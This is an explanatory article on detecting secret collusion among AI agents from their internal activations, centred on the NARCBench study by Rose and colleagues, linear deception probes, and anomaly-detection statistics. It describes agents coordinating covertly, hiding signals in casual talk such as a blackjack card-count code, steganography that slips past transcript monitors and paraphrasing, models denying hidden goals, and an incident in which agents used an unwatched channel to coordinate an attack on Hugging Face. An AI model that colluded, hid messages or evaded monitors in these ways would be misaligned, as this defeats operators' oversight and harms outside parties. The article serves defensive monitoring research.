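# Detecting collusion among AI agents from their internal activations: combining per-agent deception scores or comparing agents with each other

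## Secret collusion among AI agents and what a monitor can see

In secret collusion, two or more AI agents covertly cooperate toward an outcome that the people running them did not approve. An agent here is one running instance of a language model with its own role, instructions and messages. Developers connect agents into a multi-agent system so they can divide a job, exchange messages and produce a joint result, such as a piece of software or a decision. Colluding agents can keep their messages looking ordinary, so some researchers have begun to look for collusion in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while it reads and writes.

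Suppose a hospital asks a committee of four agents to choose between two suppliers of infusion pumps. All four read the same bids, discuss them in a shared conversation and then vote. Before the discussion, two of them receive a private instruction (the brief) to get Supplier B chosen and to hide that they are working together. They plan their tactics in a side channel that the other two cannot read. In the shared conversation, one of them raises doubts about Supplier A's maintenance record, the other says it finds them persuasive, and Supplier B wins by three votes to one. The two agents that acted on the brief are colluders, and the other two are honest agents.

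This imaginary committee is based on the main test setting in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2026), the study that deals most directly with finding collusion in activations. The first version, from April 2026, and the revised version, from late 2026, report different numbers. Both use the NARCBench benchmark, which includes committees, other work settings and a card game.

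The term "secret collusion" comes from *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* by Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024). They define collusion as agents coordinating in ways that depart from the rules the system's designer intended, and they call it secret when the agents use steganography, which conceals messages inside ordinary-looking content. The hospital's colluders fit this definition only loosely, because they plan in a private channel and need no code in the public one. An operator would want to catch both kinds of collusion, and the wider sense of the term covers both.

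Motwani and colleagues also argue that agents might collude secretly without being told to. They split an agent's objective into a main goal and side conditions, such as not committing fraud. Suppose honest work scores 5 points on the main goal, collusion scores 8, and an agent caught colluding loses 6. Open collusion then scores 2 and secret collusion 8. Open collusion scores below honest work only if the penalty exceeds the gain from colluding, but secret collusion scores highest whatever the penalty. Motwani and colleagues stress that this requires no intent to deceive, since training toward a badly specified objective could produce the same behaviour. The argument assumes that secret colluders are never caught. In this example, if a monitor caught them more than half the time, secret collusion would score less than honest work on average.

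### What a transcript can leave out

The hospital could monitor its committee by reading the transcript, the models' internal states, or both. Motwani and colleagues distinguished a monitor that can read every communication channel from one that can also inspect each agent's state. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) defines a text monitor as a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs, and an activation monitor as a lightweight classifier that reads the first model's internal activations as it generates text. The broader term "transcript monitor" covers any person, classifier or model that sees only what the agents write.

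Such a monitor has little evidence to use if the agents never state their plan. An honest agent could have written "I am concerned about Supplier A's maintenance record", and the concern may even be justified. In the revised version of their study, Rose and colleagues examined an environment designed by Shi and colleagues in which two agents judge each other's work over ten rounds. A bug keeps the agents from sending each other enough information to check the work, yet they sometimes approve it anyway. Nobody instructed them to collude. Rose and colleagues counted collusion by at least one agent in 229 of 480 rounds, and a language model acting as judge found explicit reasoning about collusion in only 2 of the 229. They add that the agents may have just judged badly, in which case there was no plan to state.

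Agents can also hide signals in ordinary text. The two colluders on the committee might agree beforehand that a question about delivery times means "call the vote now". A reader who doesn't know the code would see only an ordinary question. The operator could have another model paraphrase every message before passing it on. That would destroy a code that depends on exact wording, but not this one, because the signal is the topic of the question. Motwani and colleagues call paraphrasing insufficient for this reason, and note that it often makes the agents worse at their task.

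In perfectly secure steganography, messages that carry a secret follow exactly the same probability distribution as messages that do not, so no analysis of the text can tell them apart. The method is demanding because the agents need a shared secret key and a way to work with the probabilities from which a model picks its next word. In 2024, Motwani and colleagues found that the steganographic abilities of the models they tested were limited but growing quickly.

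Collusion may also go unnoticed simply because nobody reads the channel. In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with agents that it meant to keep apart from one another. The agents discovered that they could leave messages in a shared service for installing software, and used it as a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, reports that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board. About 700 of them went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they did not run on these evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company estimates that its current monitors would have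 alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that an internal team had noticed an agent using an earlier message board in late May, one of several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The incident is good evidence that agents will coordinate over a channel nobody watches, but because many of them wrote openly about their plans, it does little to show that catching them requires more than reading what they write.

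### Activations and linear probes

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, it computes a list of numbers, usually several thousand, and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. Qwen3-32B, one of the models Rose and colleagues tested, has 64 layers. Researchers call the list at a given layer and token the model's activations.

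A person can rarely interpret a single number in the list, but together the numbers encode what the model has drawn from its context and will use to choose its next words. For a colluder on the committee, that context includes the brief and the side-channel conversation, so its activations can differ from an honest agent's even when both write the same sentence. The activations would also differ if the two agents just had differently worded instructions, so it is hard to know which difference a detector has picked up.

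A linear probe is about the simplest tool for reading activations. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For example, if the weights are 0.6, 0 and 0.8, an agent with the activations (0.5, −1, 2) gets a score of 0.3 + 0 + 1.6 = 1.9, while one with (0.5, 1, −0.5) gets 0.3 + 0 − 0.4 = −0.1. Researchers collect activations from agents whose role they know, then use a standard statistical procedure, often logistic regression, to find the weights that best separate the colluders from the honest agents. Geometrically, the weights define a direction in the space of activations, called the deception direction, and an agent's deception score measures how far its activations lie along it. The name reflects the intended use, but training finds whatever separates the two groups of examples, which may or may not be deception.

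According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced probes in 2016 as a diagnostic tool, to find out what information a linear classifier can read from a trained model's internal states. Later researchers turned them into safety monitors. Part of their appeal is that they need little extra compute. The model has to compute its activations anyway and a probe adds only a little arithmetic, whereas a text monitor needs a second language model to read all the text.

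### AUROC and recall at 1% false alarms

A monitor raises an alarm when a score crosses a chosen threshold, but the usual measure of performance, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not take that threshold into account. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen collusion case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means that the scores carry information but tend to rank honest cases above collusion cases.

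Recall at a 1% false alarm rate is closer to what an operator needs to know. The tester sets the threshold so that at most 1% of honest cases raise an alarm, then measures the share of collusion cases the detector still catches.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no collusion when false alarms are limited to 1%. Suppose the hospital tests two detectors on 1,000 honest runs of its committee and 100 colluding ones, where a run is one complete conversation. With Detector A, 50 of the honest runs, perhaps unusually heated discussions, score higher than every colluding run, and the other 950 score lower. A random colluding run outranks a random honest one 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. But the 1% limit allows only ten honest runs to raise an alarm. To meet it, the threshold has to be set among the scores of the top 50 honest runs, which are all above the colluding runs,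 so the detector catches none of the collusion.

Detector B ranks 90 of the 100 colluding runs above every honest run. The other 10 each rank above half of the honest runs. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, which is again 0.95, but at a 1% false alarm rate it catches 90 of the colluding runs.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Recall at 1% false alarms | 0% | 90% |
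| Recall at 5% false alarms | 100% | 90% |

Detector A would be the better choice if the hospital could tolerate a 5% false-alarm rate, but operators seldom can. A hospital group with 2,000 honest committee runs a day would have to investigate 20 false alarms a day at the 1% setting and 100 at the 5% setting, possibly on days with no real collusion. Rose and colleagues also write in their revised version that AUROC does not capture performance at the strict false-alarm rates that deployment requires.

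### Who has access to activations

Reading activations requires white-box access, the ability to inspect a model's internal computation while it runs. To detect collusion, a monitor needs this access to every agent in the group. Rose and colleagues call this a strong assumption and list the settings in which it holds. Developers have white-box access when they test a model before release, and they often extend it to outside evaluators. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters can be downloaded, also has it. Companies that sell access to closed models can run probes on them, even though their customers cannot.

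The hospital could therefore probe the agents on its committee if it ran an open-weight model on its own servers. If it rented the agents from a provider, only the provider could probe them. If two of the agents ran on one company's closed model and two on a competitor's, nobody would have all four agents' activations unless the companies agreed to share them.

An operator with access to activations still needs a working monitor. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* lists three problems that hold back the adoption of probes, which are overhead, accuracy and the difficulty of raising the alarm at the right moment. Checking every token is practical only if the probe runs inside the software that serves the model. Most existing tools don't run there because they were built for research on stored activations, according to Khatri (2026) in *Undercurrent*. Khatri's own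 open-source library runs probes while a model generates, and a probe can stop a request before the next token appears. This saves operators of open-weight models some engineering work, but what a monitor should compute from the activations of a whole group remains an open question.

Researchers have tried three approaches to detecting collusion from agents' activations. Decision-level fusion reduces each agent's activations to one deception score and applies a rule to the scores, for instance flagging a committee of four agents when the highest score exceeds a threshold. Centralised fusion feeds the full activations of all four agents into one classifier, which produces a single result for the committee. Correlation-based detection uses the relationships between the agents' activations, without deception scores.

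## From a single-agent deception probe to one score per agent

The method that Rose and colleagues apply to groups began as a way to monitor one model at a time. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B, which they had instructed to be either honest or deceptive. They tested the probes on scenarios such as a model hiding insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a test, and reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. But the probes raised false alarms on honest text about deception. On a committee, that could happen whenever an honest agent accused another agent of hiding something.

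Later results with such probes were mixed. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) notes that probes of this type performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers often test probes on models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it, and count each denial as a lie. The paper points out that the model may not believe it has the goal, in which case a probe is right to score the denial as honest.

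Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got stronger results by training on far more data. Half of their 163,016 transcripts contain a statement the model should be able to recognize as false, usually because it contradicts something earlier in the transcript. They tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where an agent carries out a user's task and, in some runs, a hidden side task. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and measured how the probe's score differed between the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest text monitor that was given only the agent's actions. The advantage was larger at a 1% false alarm rate. On the largest Qwen model they tested, one probe's detection rate for steps taken after the side task began was at least 25 percentage points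 higher than that of a text monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. They still warn that false alarms may be a problem in real deployments.

A probe can also miss a hidden goal that is inactive at the time of the reading. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer paying business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so when asked. The model behaved normally with free users. Their probe detected the false denials to business customers with an AUROC of 0.997, but the AUROC fell to 0.75 when free users asked the same question. One explanation is that the model does not "believe" it has the goal while talking to a free user.

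### Deception probes in a multi-agent game

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) applies single-agent detectors to a game with five crewmates and two impostors. The crewmates try to complete tasks and vote out the impostors, who try to kill crewmates without getting caught. The impostors' instructions name both impostors, so they know they are on the same side. The game resembles a committee with two colluders, except that its rules allow the deception.

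The probes read activations from layer 20 of 40 in Microsoft's Phi-4 model. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained some of them on examples from outside the game, such as question-and-answer pairs with instructions to pretend to be honest or dishonest. They defined lying as intentionally saying something false, and deception as any action or statement, true or false, meant to mislead. Another language model labelled the players' outputs. A probe trained on data from outside the game reached an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception.

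The higher figure needs careful interpretation because the deception label almost coincides with being an impostor. The probe may partly detect which role the instructions assigned, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that it might be detecting words associated with "impostor" or "crewmate". Their probes also failed to detect wrong answers to factual questions when no instruction mentioned dishonesty. The researchers suggest that the model was not trying to deceive anyone in those cases.

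They also tested a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features with short descriptions. A feature described as promoting honesty separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967. A feature described as "contexts involving deception" had an AUROC of 0.182, so it tended to be more active in crewmates. Perhaps it responds when players discuss deception, which would resemble the false alarms that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found. All of these detectors scored one player's output at a time, and none combined the scores of the two impostors.

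### The NARCBench runs

To train a probe on collusion, Rose and colleagues needed conversations where they knew which agents were colluding. The training part of NARCBench, CORE, has 50 committee scenarios from 17 domains, including medical ethics, insurance and sports. In each scenario, four agents discuss two options and vote. Each has a collusion run, in which two agents receive a brief, and a control run, in which all four receive honest instructions.

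In one scenario, four agents on a hospital committee decide which of two patients gets a liver. The medical protocol slightly favours Patient A, but two of the agents learn from their brief that the hospital's largest benefactor wants the liver to go to Patient B. These two agree on tactics in a private round. All four agents then debate for three public rounds and vote in a fourth.

TRANSFER tests whether a detector trained on committees also works elsewhere. It covers six work settings with six scenarios each. Every scenario again has a collusion run and a control run, which makes 72 runs. In the revised version, Rose and colleagues audited Qwen3-32B's 36 collusion runs by hand to confirm that the agents had tried to collude.

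| Setting | What the two colluders do | Collusion confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | One submits code with a security flaw; the other's review raises only cosmetic points | 6 of 6 runs |
| Stock recommendations | One praises a stock they both hold; the other criticises the alternatives | 4 of 6 |
| Software release | One writes flawed code; the other writes tests that miss the flaw | 4 of 6 |
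| Knowledge base | One writes a biased entry; the other approves it | 6 of 6 |
| Research report | One leaves out contrary studies; the other writes up the conclusion they want | 6 of 6 |
| News article | Both shift the framing of the story a little in each round | 4 of 6 |

STEGO is a blackjack game with four players. The agents play 20 sessions, each once with collusion and once without, for 40 runs. One colluder keeps a running count of the cards, which shows whether the remaining deck favours the players, and signals the count through casual table talk. The other reads the signal and adjusts its bets. Each pair invents its own code before the session. In one session, a question meant the count was negative, a brief factual statement meant it was neutral, and an enthusiastic remark meant it was high.

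Agents do not always follow their brief, so labels based only on which agents were briefed would be wrong in some runs. In the revised version, Rose and colleagues kept a CORE collusion run only if both colluders voted for the assigned option and their messages showed signs of coordination. This left 36 of the 50 collusion runs, plus the 50 control runs. In the first version, they excluded only the four collusion runs in which neither agent followed the brief.

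In the other two parts of the benchmark, a run counts as collusion if the agents try to collude, even if they fail. In code review, honest reviewers almost always spotted the planted flaw. In blackjack, the colluder who reads the signals should bet more as the count rises. The correlation between bets and count averaged 0.42 over the 20 sessions, but it was −0.88 in one session, where the colluder tended to bet more when it should have bet less. Rose and colleagues kept all 20 sessions because they found that even the unsuccessful pairs were trying to use their signalling code.

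Strict filtering gives cleaner examples of collusion, but it also removes the decliners, agents that received the brief and refused it. The probe in the revised version therefore never trains on an agent that has the brief in its context but behaves honestly.

### From activations to a score

Rose and colleagues take an agent's system prompt, its user prompt for a given round and the public message it wrote in that round. They record the activations at the last token of this text. Those activations can reflect everything that comes before that token. For Qwen3-32B they use layers 26 to 30 of 64, since earlier research suggests that middle layers represent meaning best. They train and test a probe at each layer and report the average AUROC.

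They average each agent's activations over the three public rounds on CORE, but use only the final round on TRANSFER and STEGO. They then standardise the result, subtracting the training examples' mean from each number and dividing by their standard deviation, so that all the numbers are on the same scale.

The training examples come only from CORE's collusion runs. If z is an agent's list of standardised activations, logistic regression estimates the probability that the agent is a colluder as 1/(1 + e^−(w·z + b)), where w is a list of weights, one for each number in z, and b is a constant. Training chooses the w and b that best fit the known roles, with a penalty on large weights. Dividing w by its length gives the deception direction, d, and the agent's deception score is s = z·d.

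Suppose a model had only two activations per token. Agent A's are (7, 2.6), (8, 2.8) and (12, 2.7) in the three rounds, and average (9, 2.7). Across the four agents in the table below, the first activation has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and the second has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Agent A's standardised activations are therefore (−0.2, 1.4).

| Agent | Role | Average activations | Standardised | Score |
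|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Colluder | (9, 2.7) | (−0.2, 1.4) | 1.0 |
| B | Colluder | (17, 2.1) | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.0 |
| C | Honest | (11, 1.3) | (0.2, −1.4) | −1.0 |
| D | Honest | (3, 1.9) | (−1.4, −0.2) | −1.0 |

If logistic regression returns the weights (1.5, 2), their length is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5, so the deception direction is (0.6, 0.8). Agent A's score is −0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.0. A new agent with average activations of (16, 2.8) would have standardised activations of (1.2, 1.6) and a score of 2.0, which is higher than either colluder's score in the training data.

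The scores can shift for reasons unrelated to collusion. Suppose that reading computer code raises the first activation by 10 in every agent. Agent C's average activations would then be (21, 1.3), and its score would rise from −1.0 to 0.2 though it is no less honest. The other agents' scores in the run would also rise by 1.2, so the ranking would stay the same, but a threshold chosen on committees might now flag honest agents that are reading code.

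The real probe has to find a direction among far more numbers, because Qwen3-32B has 5,120 activations per token at each layer. The 36 collusion runs in the revised version provide only 144 agents, half of them colluders. With so few examples and so many dimensions, a linear probe can nearly always separate its training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so its accuracy has to be measured on new data. For CORE, Rose and colleagues train on 16 of the 17 domains, test on the one left out, and repeat this for every domain. For TRANSFER and STEGO, they train on all of CORE and test without retraining.

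### Safeguards against reading the prompt

A probe could do well on these tests just by recognising how the briefs are worded. To make this harder, Rose and colleagues wrote each scenario by hand and varied the motive for colluding and the private channel, which might be a Bloomberg Terminal or a conversation in a stairwell. The agents' names come from a pool of 60, and the same four names appear in both the collusion and control runs of a scenario. Some honest agents have forceful personas and some colluders have low-key ones, so a forceful tone does not identify a colluder.

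They also kept the brief out of the user prompts. In the final voting round of a CORE run, all four agents receive exactly the same user prompt. This is a limited safeguard because the CORE activations come from the three earlier discussion rounds, where the user prompts change as the discussion grows.

More importantly, each colluder's brief is in its system prompt, so it stays in context throughout. In the liver scenario, one colluder is encouraged to invent clinical details, while an honest agent is asked to check that the data are complete. The safeguards make it harder for the probe to rely on a particular phrase, but it could still learn to distinguish the two kinds of instruction.

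Rose and colleagues also split the honest agents into two random groups and trained a "null probe" to distinguish them. It performed no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49 in the first version. This is good evidence that their procedure does not find differences where there are none, but it is little evidence about what the real probe detects. Both groups had honest instructions, so the null probe would have performed at chance even if the real probe only recognised which instructions an agent had been given.

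### Six types of probe

In the revised version, Rose and colleagues compared logistic regression with five other ways to calculate the deception score:

- Multi-layer logistic regression fits a separate probe at each of the five layers and averages the scores.
- Difference of means uses the direction that runs from the average honest agent to the average colluder.
- Linear artificial tomography subtracts one agent's activations from another's in pairs of colluders and honest agents, then finds the direction in which these differences vary most.
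- The attention probe and the multi-layer perceptron are small neural networks, which can learn more complicated boundaries than a linear probe can.

The table shows the average AUROC on TRANSFER and STEGO for each of the four models they tested.

| Model | Logistic regression | Multi-layer logistic regression | Difference of means | Attention | Multi-layer perceptron | Linear artificial tomography |
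|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Logistic regression performed best on two models and was a close second on the other two. The neural networks mostly did worse, probably because 144 agents are too few to train them well. Hollinsworth and colleagues, who had about a thousand times as many examples, found little difference between simple and complex probes on most of the larger models they tested. The exception was Kimi K3, where their two most elaborate probes reached an AUROC of 0.98 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.89 for a set of linear probes.

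The comparison by Rose and colleagues may slightly favor ordinary logistic regression. They tuned its settings and got the best results by stopping training after eight iterations, before it had converged, but they let the multi-layer version run for up to 1,000. On the other hand, each figure in the table averages the results of five methods for judging the group, and one of those methods ignores deception scores. Its result is the same for every type of probe, so the gaps between probes in the table are about a fifth smaller than they would be without it.

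### Colluding without lying

Linear probes that detect lies and those that detect colluders use much the same arithmetic but different labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues label a transcript by whether the model's final reply includes a statement it believes to be false, whereas Rose and colleagues label an agent by its role in the whole run.

A colluder can collude without lying. In the stock scenarios, one colluder can point out real strengths of the chosen stock while the other points out real risks of the alternatives. In the knowledge-base scenarios, the colluder who approves the biased entry writes its own entry honestly to avoid suspicion. A blackjack signal can be a question, which is neither true nor false. A probe for false statements may miss such messages, and Hollinsworth and colleagues do not aim to detect statements that are misleading but true. According to *Deception and Communication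 in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents playing the game Among Us deceive mainly by being evasive, and less by telling outright lies.

A probe trained on roles could catch these colluders, and labeling roles doesn't require establishing what the model believes. But the labels are coarse, because a colluder keeps its label even when it makes a harmless remark about the agenda. Averaging over three rounds mixes that remark with the ones that advance the plan.

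Role labels also take more work to produce for each new model. Hollinsworth and colleagues can use the same transcripts to train probes on many models, because the transcript itself usually shows which statements are false. Rose and colleagues have to generate new conversations and check whether the agents colluded. In the revised version, GPT-OSS-20B produced no usable collusion runs in three of the six TRANSFER settings, because its agents refused the brief or the runs failed the audit.

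CORE also has no agents that deceive on their own. Every agent with a hidden aim has a brief, a partner and a private channel, and no honest agent has any of these. The probe may respond to any of these differences. If only one agent on the committee choosing infusion pumps had a secret instruction to favour Supplier B, the probe might give it a high deception score even though it had nobody to collude with.

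## Why collusion might be visible only in the group

A deception score describes one agent, but it takes at least two to collude. In the first version of their study, Rose and colleagues inferred that a monitor has to examine how the agents' internal states relate to each other. Their argument combines three different claims:

- The definitional claim is that collusion takes two or more agents, so no agent can collude by itself.
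- The statistical claim is that each colluder looks normal on its own, and the evidence lies only in how the agents vary together.
- The practical claim is that each colluder looks slightly unusual, and a monitor can catch more collusion by combining these weak signals.

Collusion requires at least two agents by definition, but that does not imply that it can be detected only by comparing agents. A phone call also takes two people, yet anyone who overhears one end of it knows that a call is taking place. Similarly, if a colluder's activations reflect that it has a secret partner, a monitor might detect the collusion from that agent alone.

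The first version's results suggest that this often happens in NARCBench. The highest deception score in each run was enough on its own to separate collusion runs from control runs with an AUROC of 0.81 on TRANSFER and 0.99 on STEGO. Rose and colleagues explain that at least one colluder typically stands out from the honest agents. This is evidence against the statistical claim, at least for agents with explicit instructions, though a lone deceiver might also score highly.

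### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

The first version uses terms from *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a survey of methods for finding unusual patterns in data. The survey distinguishes three types of anomaly. A point anomaly is a single data point that is unusual compared with the rest, such as a card payment far above the cardholder's normal spending. A contextual anomaly is unusual only in its context. A $1,000 shopping bill may be normal for someone at Christmas but not in July. A collective anomaly is a set of related data points that is unusual as a whole, even if each point is ordinary. In a recording of a heartbeat, a single low reading is ordinary, but an abnormally long series of them can indicate a premature contraction.

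All three could occur on the hospital's committee. A deception score far above the other agents' scores would be a point anomaly. A score that is normal for agents reading computer code but high for agents comparing bids would be a contextual anomaly. And if one agent kept raising doubts about Supplier A and the same colleague kept finding them persuasive, the pattern could be a collective anomaly even though each message was reasonable.

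Rose and colleagues classify collusion as a collective anomaly, by which they mean a group that is unusual even though none of its members is. The survey defines the term more weakly, saying only that the members may not be unusual by themselves. Rose and colleagues also write that a single colluder's activations may look "only mildly unusual", which fits the practical claim better than the statistical one.

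The first version also credits the survey by Chandola and colleagues with the distinction between centralised fusion, decision-level fusion and correlation-based detection. That attribution looks doubtful. The survey groups methods by technique, such as classification, clustering and statistical modelling. It mentions distributed detection briefly in its discussions of sensor networks and future research, but neither passage contains the three categories. It also leaves out methods for detecting collective anomalies, because these need a separate discussion. The revised version no longer cites the survey, but the three categories are still a useful way to sort collusion detectors.

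In their survey, Chandola and colleagues describe a simple method that checks how common each attribute of a data point is, then combines the results. It cannot detect a data point whose values are each common but rarely occur together. A monitor that scores each agent separately and adds up the scores has the same weakness, so it can miss collusion when each agent looks normal and only the combination is unusual.

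### An example with random bits

Suppose each of four agents outputs a 0 or a 1 in every round. Honest agents choose at random, independently of each other. Two colluders copy their outputs from a shared secret list of random bits, so their outputs always match. Each colluder's output still looks exactly like a series of fair coin flips. A monitor that sees only one agent's bits can do no better than guess whether that agent is colluding, no matter how long it watches.

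Comparing the agents reveals the collusion quickly. Two honest agents match in any given round with probability 1/2, so they match ten times in a row with probability 1/1024, or about 0.1%. If the colluding pair is unknown, the monitor has to check all six pairs, which raises the chance that at least one honest pair matches ten times in a row to about 6/1024, or 0.6%. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever any pair matches ten times in a row would catch every colluding pair and keep its false alarm rate below 1%.

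The monitor needs more evidence in larger groups because more pairs of agents can match by chance. Eight agents form 28 pairs, so the chance of a false alarm after ten rounds rises to about 2.7%. The monitor would have to wait for 12 straight matches to bring that chance back below 1%.

Comparing every pair of agents can still miss collusion. Suppose two of three colluders output random bits and the third chooses its bit to make the total number of 1s even. Any two of the three match half the time, as honest agents do. A monitor would have to look at all three together to detect that the total is never odd.

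Statisticians have studied a continuous version of the same problem. In *Detection of correlations*, Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi (2011) ask whether the numbers in a long, normally distributed list are all independent or whether a small, unknown subset is correlated. *Detection of Correlations with Adaptive Sensing* (2013) contrasts this with the problem of detecting a subset whose average has shifted. Each number in a shifted subset provides some evidence by itself, but if the numbers are only correlated, the evidence appears only when they are examined together.

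The statistical claim can therefore be true, but the example assumes that the monitor sees only the bits. A colluding language model would also have the secret list in its context, and this might show up in its activations. The claim is thus more plausible for a monitor that reads transcripts than for one that reads activations.

Collusion might still be visible only in the group's activations if honest agents had secrets too. Suppose every agent on the hospital's committee had confidential notes from a different department, and the only sign of collusion was that two sets of notes contained the same plan. Each agent's internal state might then look ordinary, and only comparing the agents would reveal the shared plan. NARCBench does not test this case, because its honest agents have no private channel.

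Matching outputs are also weaker evidence of collusion in practice than in the example. Honest agents often run on the same model and read the same conversation, so they tend to agree more often than independent coin flips would. A monitor has to know how similar honest agents normally are before it can treat similarity as suspicious. In the revised version, Rose and colleagues acknowledge that agents' deception scores will not generally be independent either.

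### Adding up weak signals

The practical claim needs no such perfect disguise. Suppose honest agents' deception scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while colluders' scores have the same spread but a mean of 1.5. If the scores are independent, a monitor of a four-agent committee with two colluders would perform as follows:

| Scores the monitor adds up | AUROC | Recall at 1% false alarms |
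|---|---|---|
| One colluder's | 0.86 | 20% |
| Both colluders' | 0.93 | 42% |
| All four agents' | 0.86 | 20% |

Using both colluders' scores doubles the share of collusion the monitor catches, but this requires knowing which two agents to watch. If the monitor adds up all four agents' scores, the noise from the two honest agents cancels out the entire benefit of including the second colluder's score. Combining scores also helps less if the colluders' scores tend to be wrong in the same direction, for instance because both agents are reading the same unusual document.

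Some evidence from agents' behaviour also favours combining several kinds of signal. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion in cooperative multi-agent systems, reports that no single signal captures collusion. What agents do and what they say can point to different conclusions, and adding a private channel between otherwise benign agents can increase collusion. However, these signals are different types of behaviour rather than readings from different agents, so the results do not show that each agent looks normal on its own.

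### What counts as collusion

To test a detector, researchers need to decide which groups are colluding. In *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, Foxabbott et al. (2023) use game theory to define collusion. They model agents as players who repeatedly choose actions with incomplete information. Each player has a utility, a number that measures how well it does. In Rose and colleagues' summary of the definition, two or more agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense.

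The definition compares two ways the whole group could behave. Suppose each of the four agents on the committee gets a utility of 5 when all of them are honest. If two agents switch to a plan that gives each of them 8 and leaves the other two with 3 each, the new behaviour is "weakly collusive" relative to the old. It is "strongly collusive" if both ways of behaving are also Nash equilibria, meaning no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. Foxabbott et al. do not require a secret agreement or an intention to collude, because the harm is the same without them.

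In the revised version, Rose and colleagues object that language models may not have coherent utilities. They also point out that the victim may not be an agent. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they harmed an outside company, and no agent was worse off. Finally, they argue that agents who never communicate are merely coordinating.

Rose and colleagues define a group of two or more agents as colluding at a given time if all its members have communicated with each other by then and every member takes a harmful action. An outside party, such as the operator, decides which actions are harmful. Communication can be indirect, and it includes observing what another agent has done. The researchers would prefer to also require that the communication caused the harmful actions, but a monitor would have to rerun the conversation without certain messages to check this, so they settle for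 a correlation between the two.

*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), a study of collusion in simulated social media and online shopping, uses a third definition that is closer to everyday usage.

| | Foxabbott et al. | Rose and colleagues, revised version | *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest group | Two agents | Two agents | Two agents |
| Secrecy | Not required | Not required | Required |
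| Communication | Not required | Required, but may be indirect | Not required |
| Benefit to colluders | Required | Not measured | Required |
| Who is harmed | Other agents | Other agents or outsiders | Others |

The definition that Rose and colleagues adopt can classify an honest agent as a colluder. In the hospital example, Supplier B won by three votes to one, so the colluders must have persuaded one honest agent. That agent communicated with the colluders and voted as they did, so if a vote for Supplier B counts as harmful, the definition puts all three in one colluding group. Adding a causation requirement would not exclude the agent, because the colluders' messages caused its vote. Under the definition of Foxabbott et al., the agent could instead be a victim if its utility depends on the hospital making a good choice.

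The labels in NARCBench avoid this problem because they follow the roles that the agents received, but as a result they do not quite match the formal definition. Similarly, in the environment by Shi and colleagues, Rose and colleagues counted a round as collusion if at least one agent colluded, although their own definition requires two.

### Testing for an unknown group

Whichever definition the operator chooses, the monitor has to decide between the null hypothesis that no group of agents is colluding and the alternative that at least one group is. Rose and colleagues use this formulation in the revised version because they want to detect collusion, not necessarily identify the agents responsible. The audits in *Colosseum*, by contrast, assume that the auditor already knows which agents belong to the coalition.

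Among n agents, there are 2^n − n − 1 possible groups of two or more. Each agent is either in a group or not, which gives 2^n combinations, but one of these is empty and n contain a single agent. Four agents can form six pairs, four groups of three and one group of four, or 11 groups.

| Agents | Pairs | All groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 8 | 28 | 247 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |

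The alternative hypothesis, that some group of agents is colluding, is "composite" because it covers many possibilities, which differ in which agents are colluding and how strongly they affect the scores. Ideally, the monitor would use a uniformly most powerful test, which in every one of these cases would detect collusion at least as often as any other test with the same false alarm rate.

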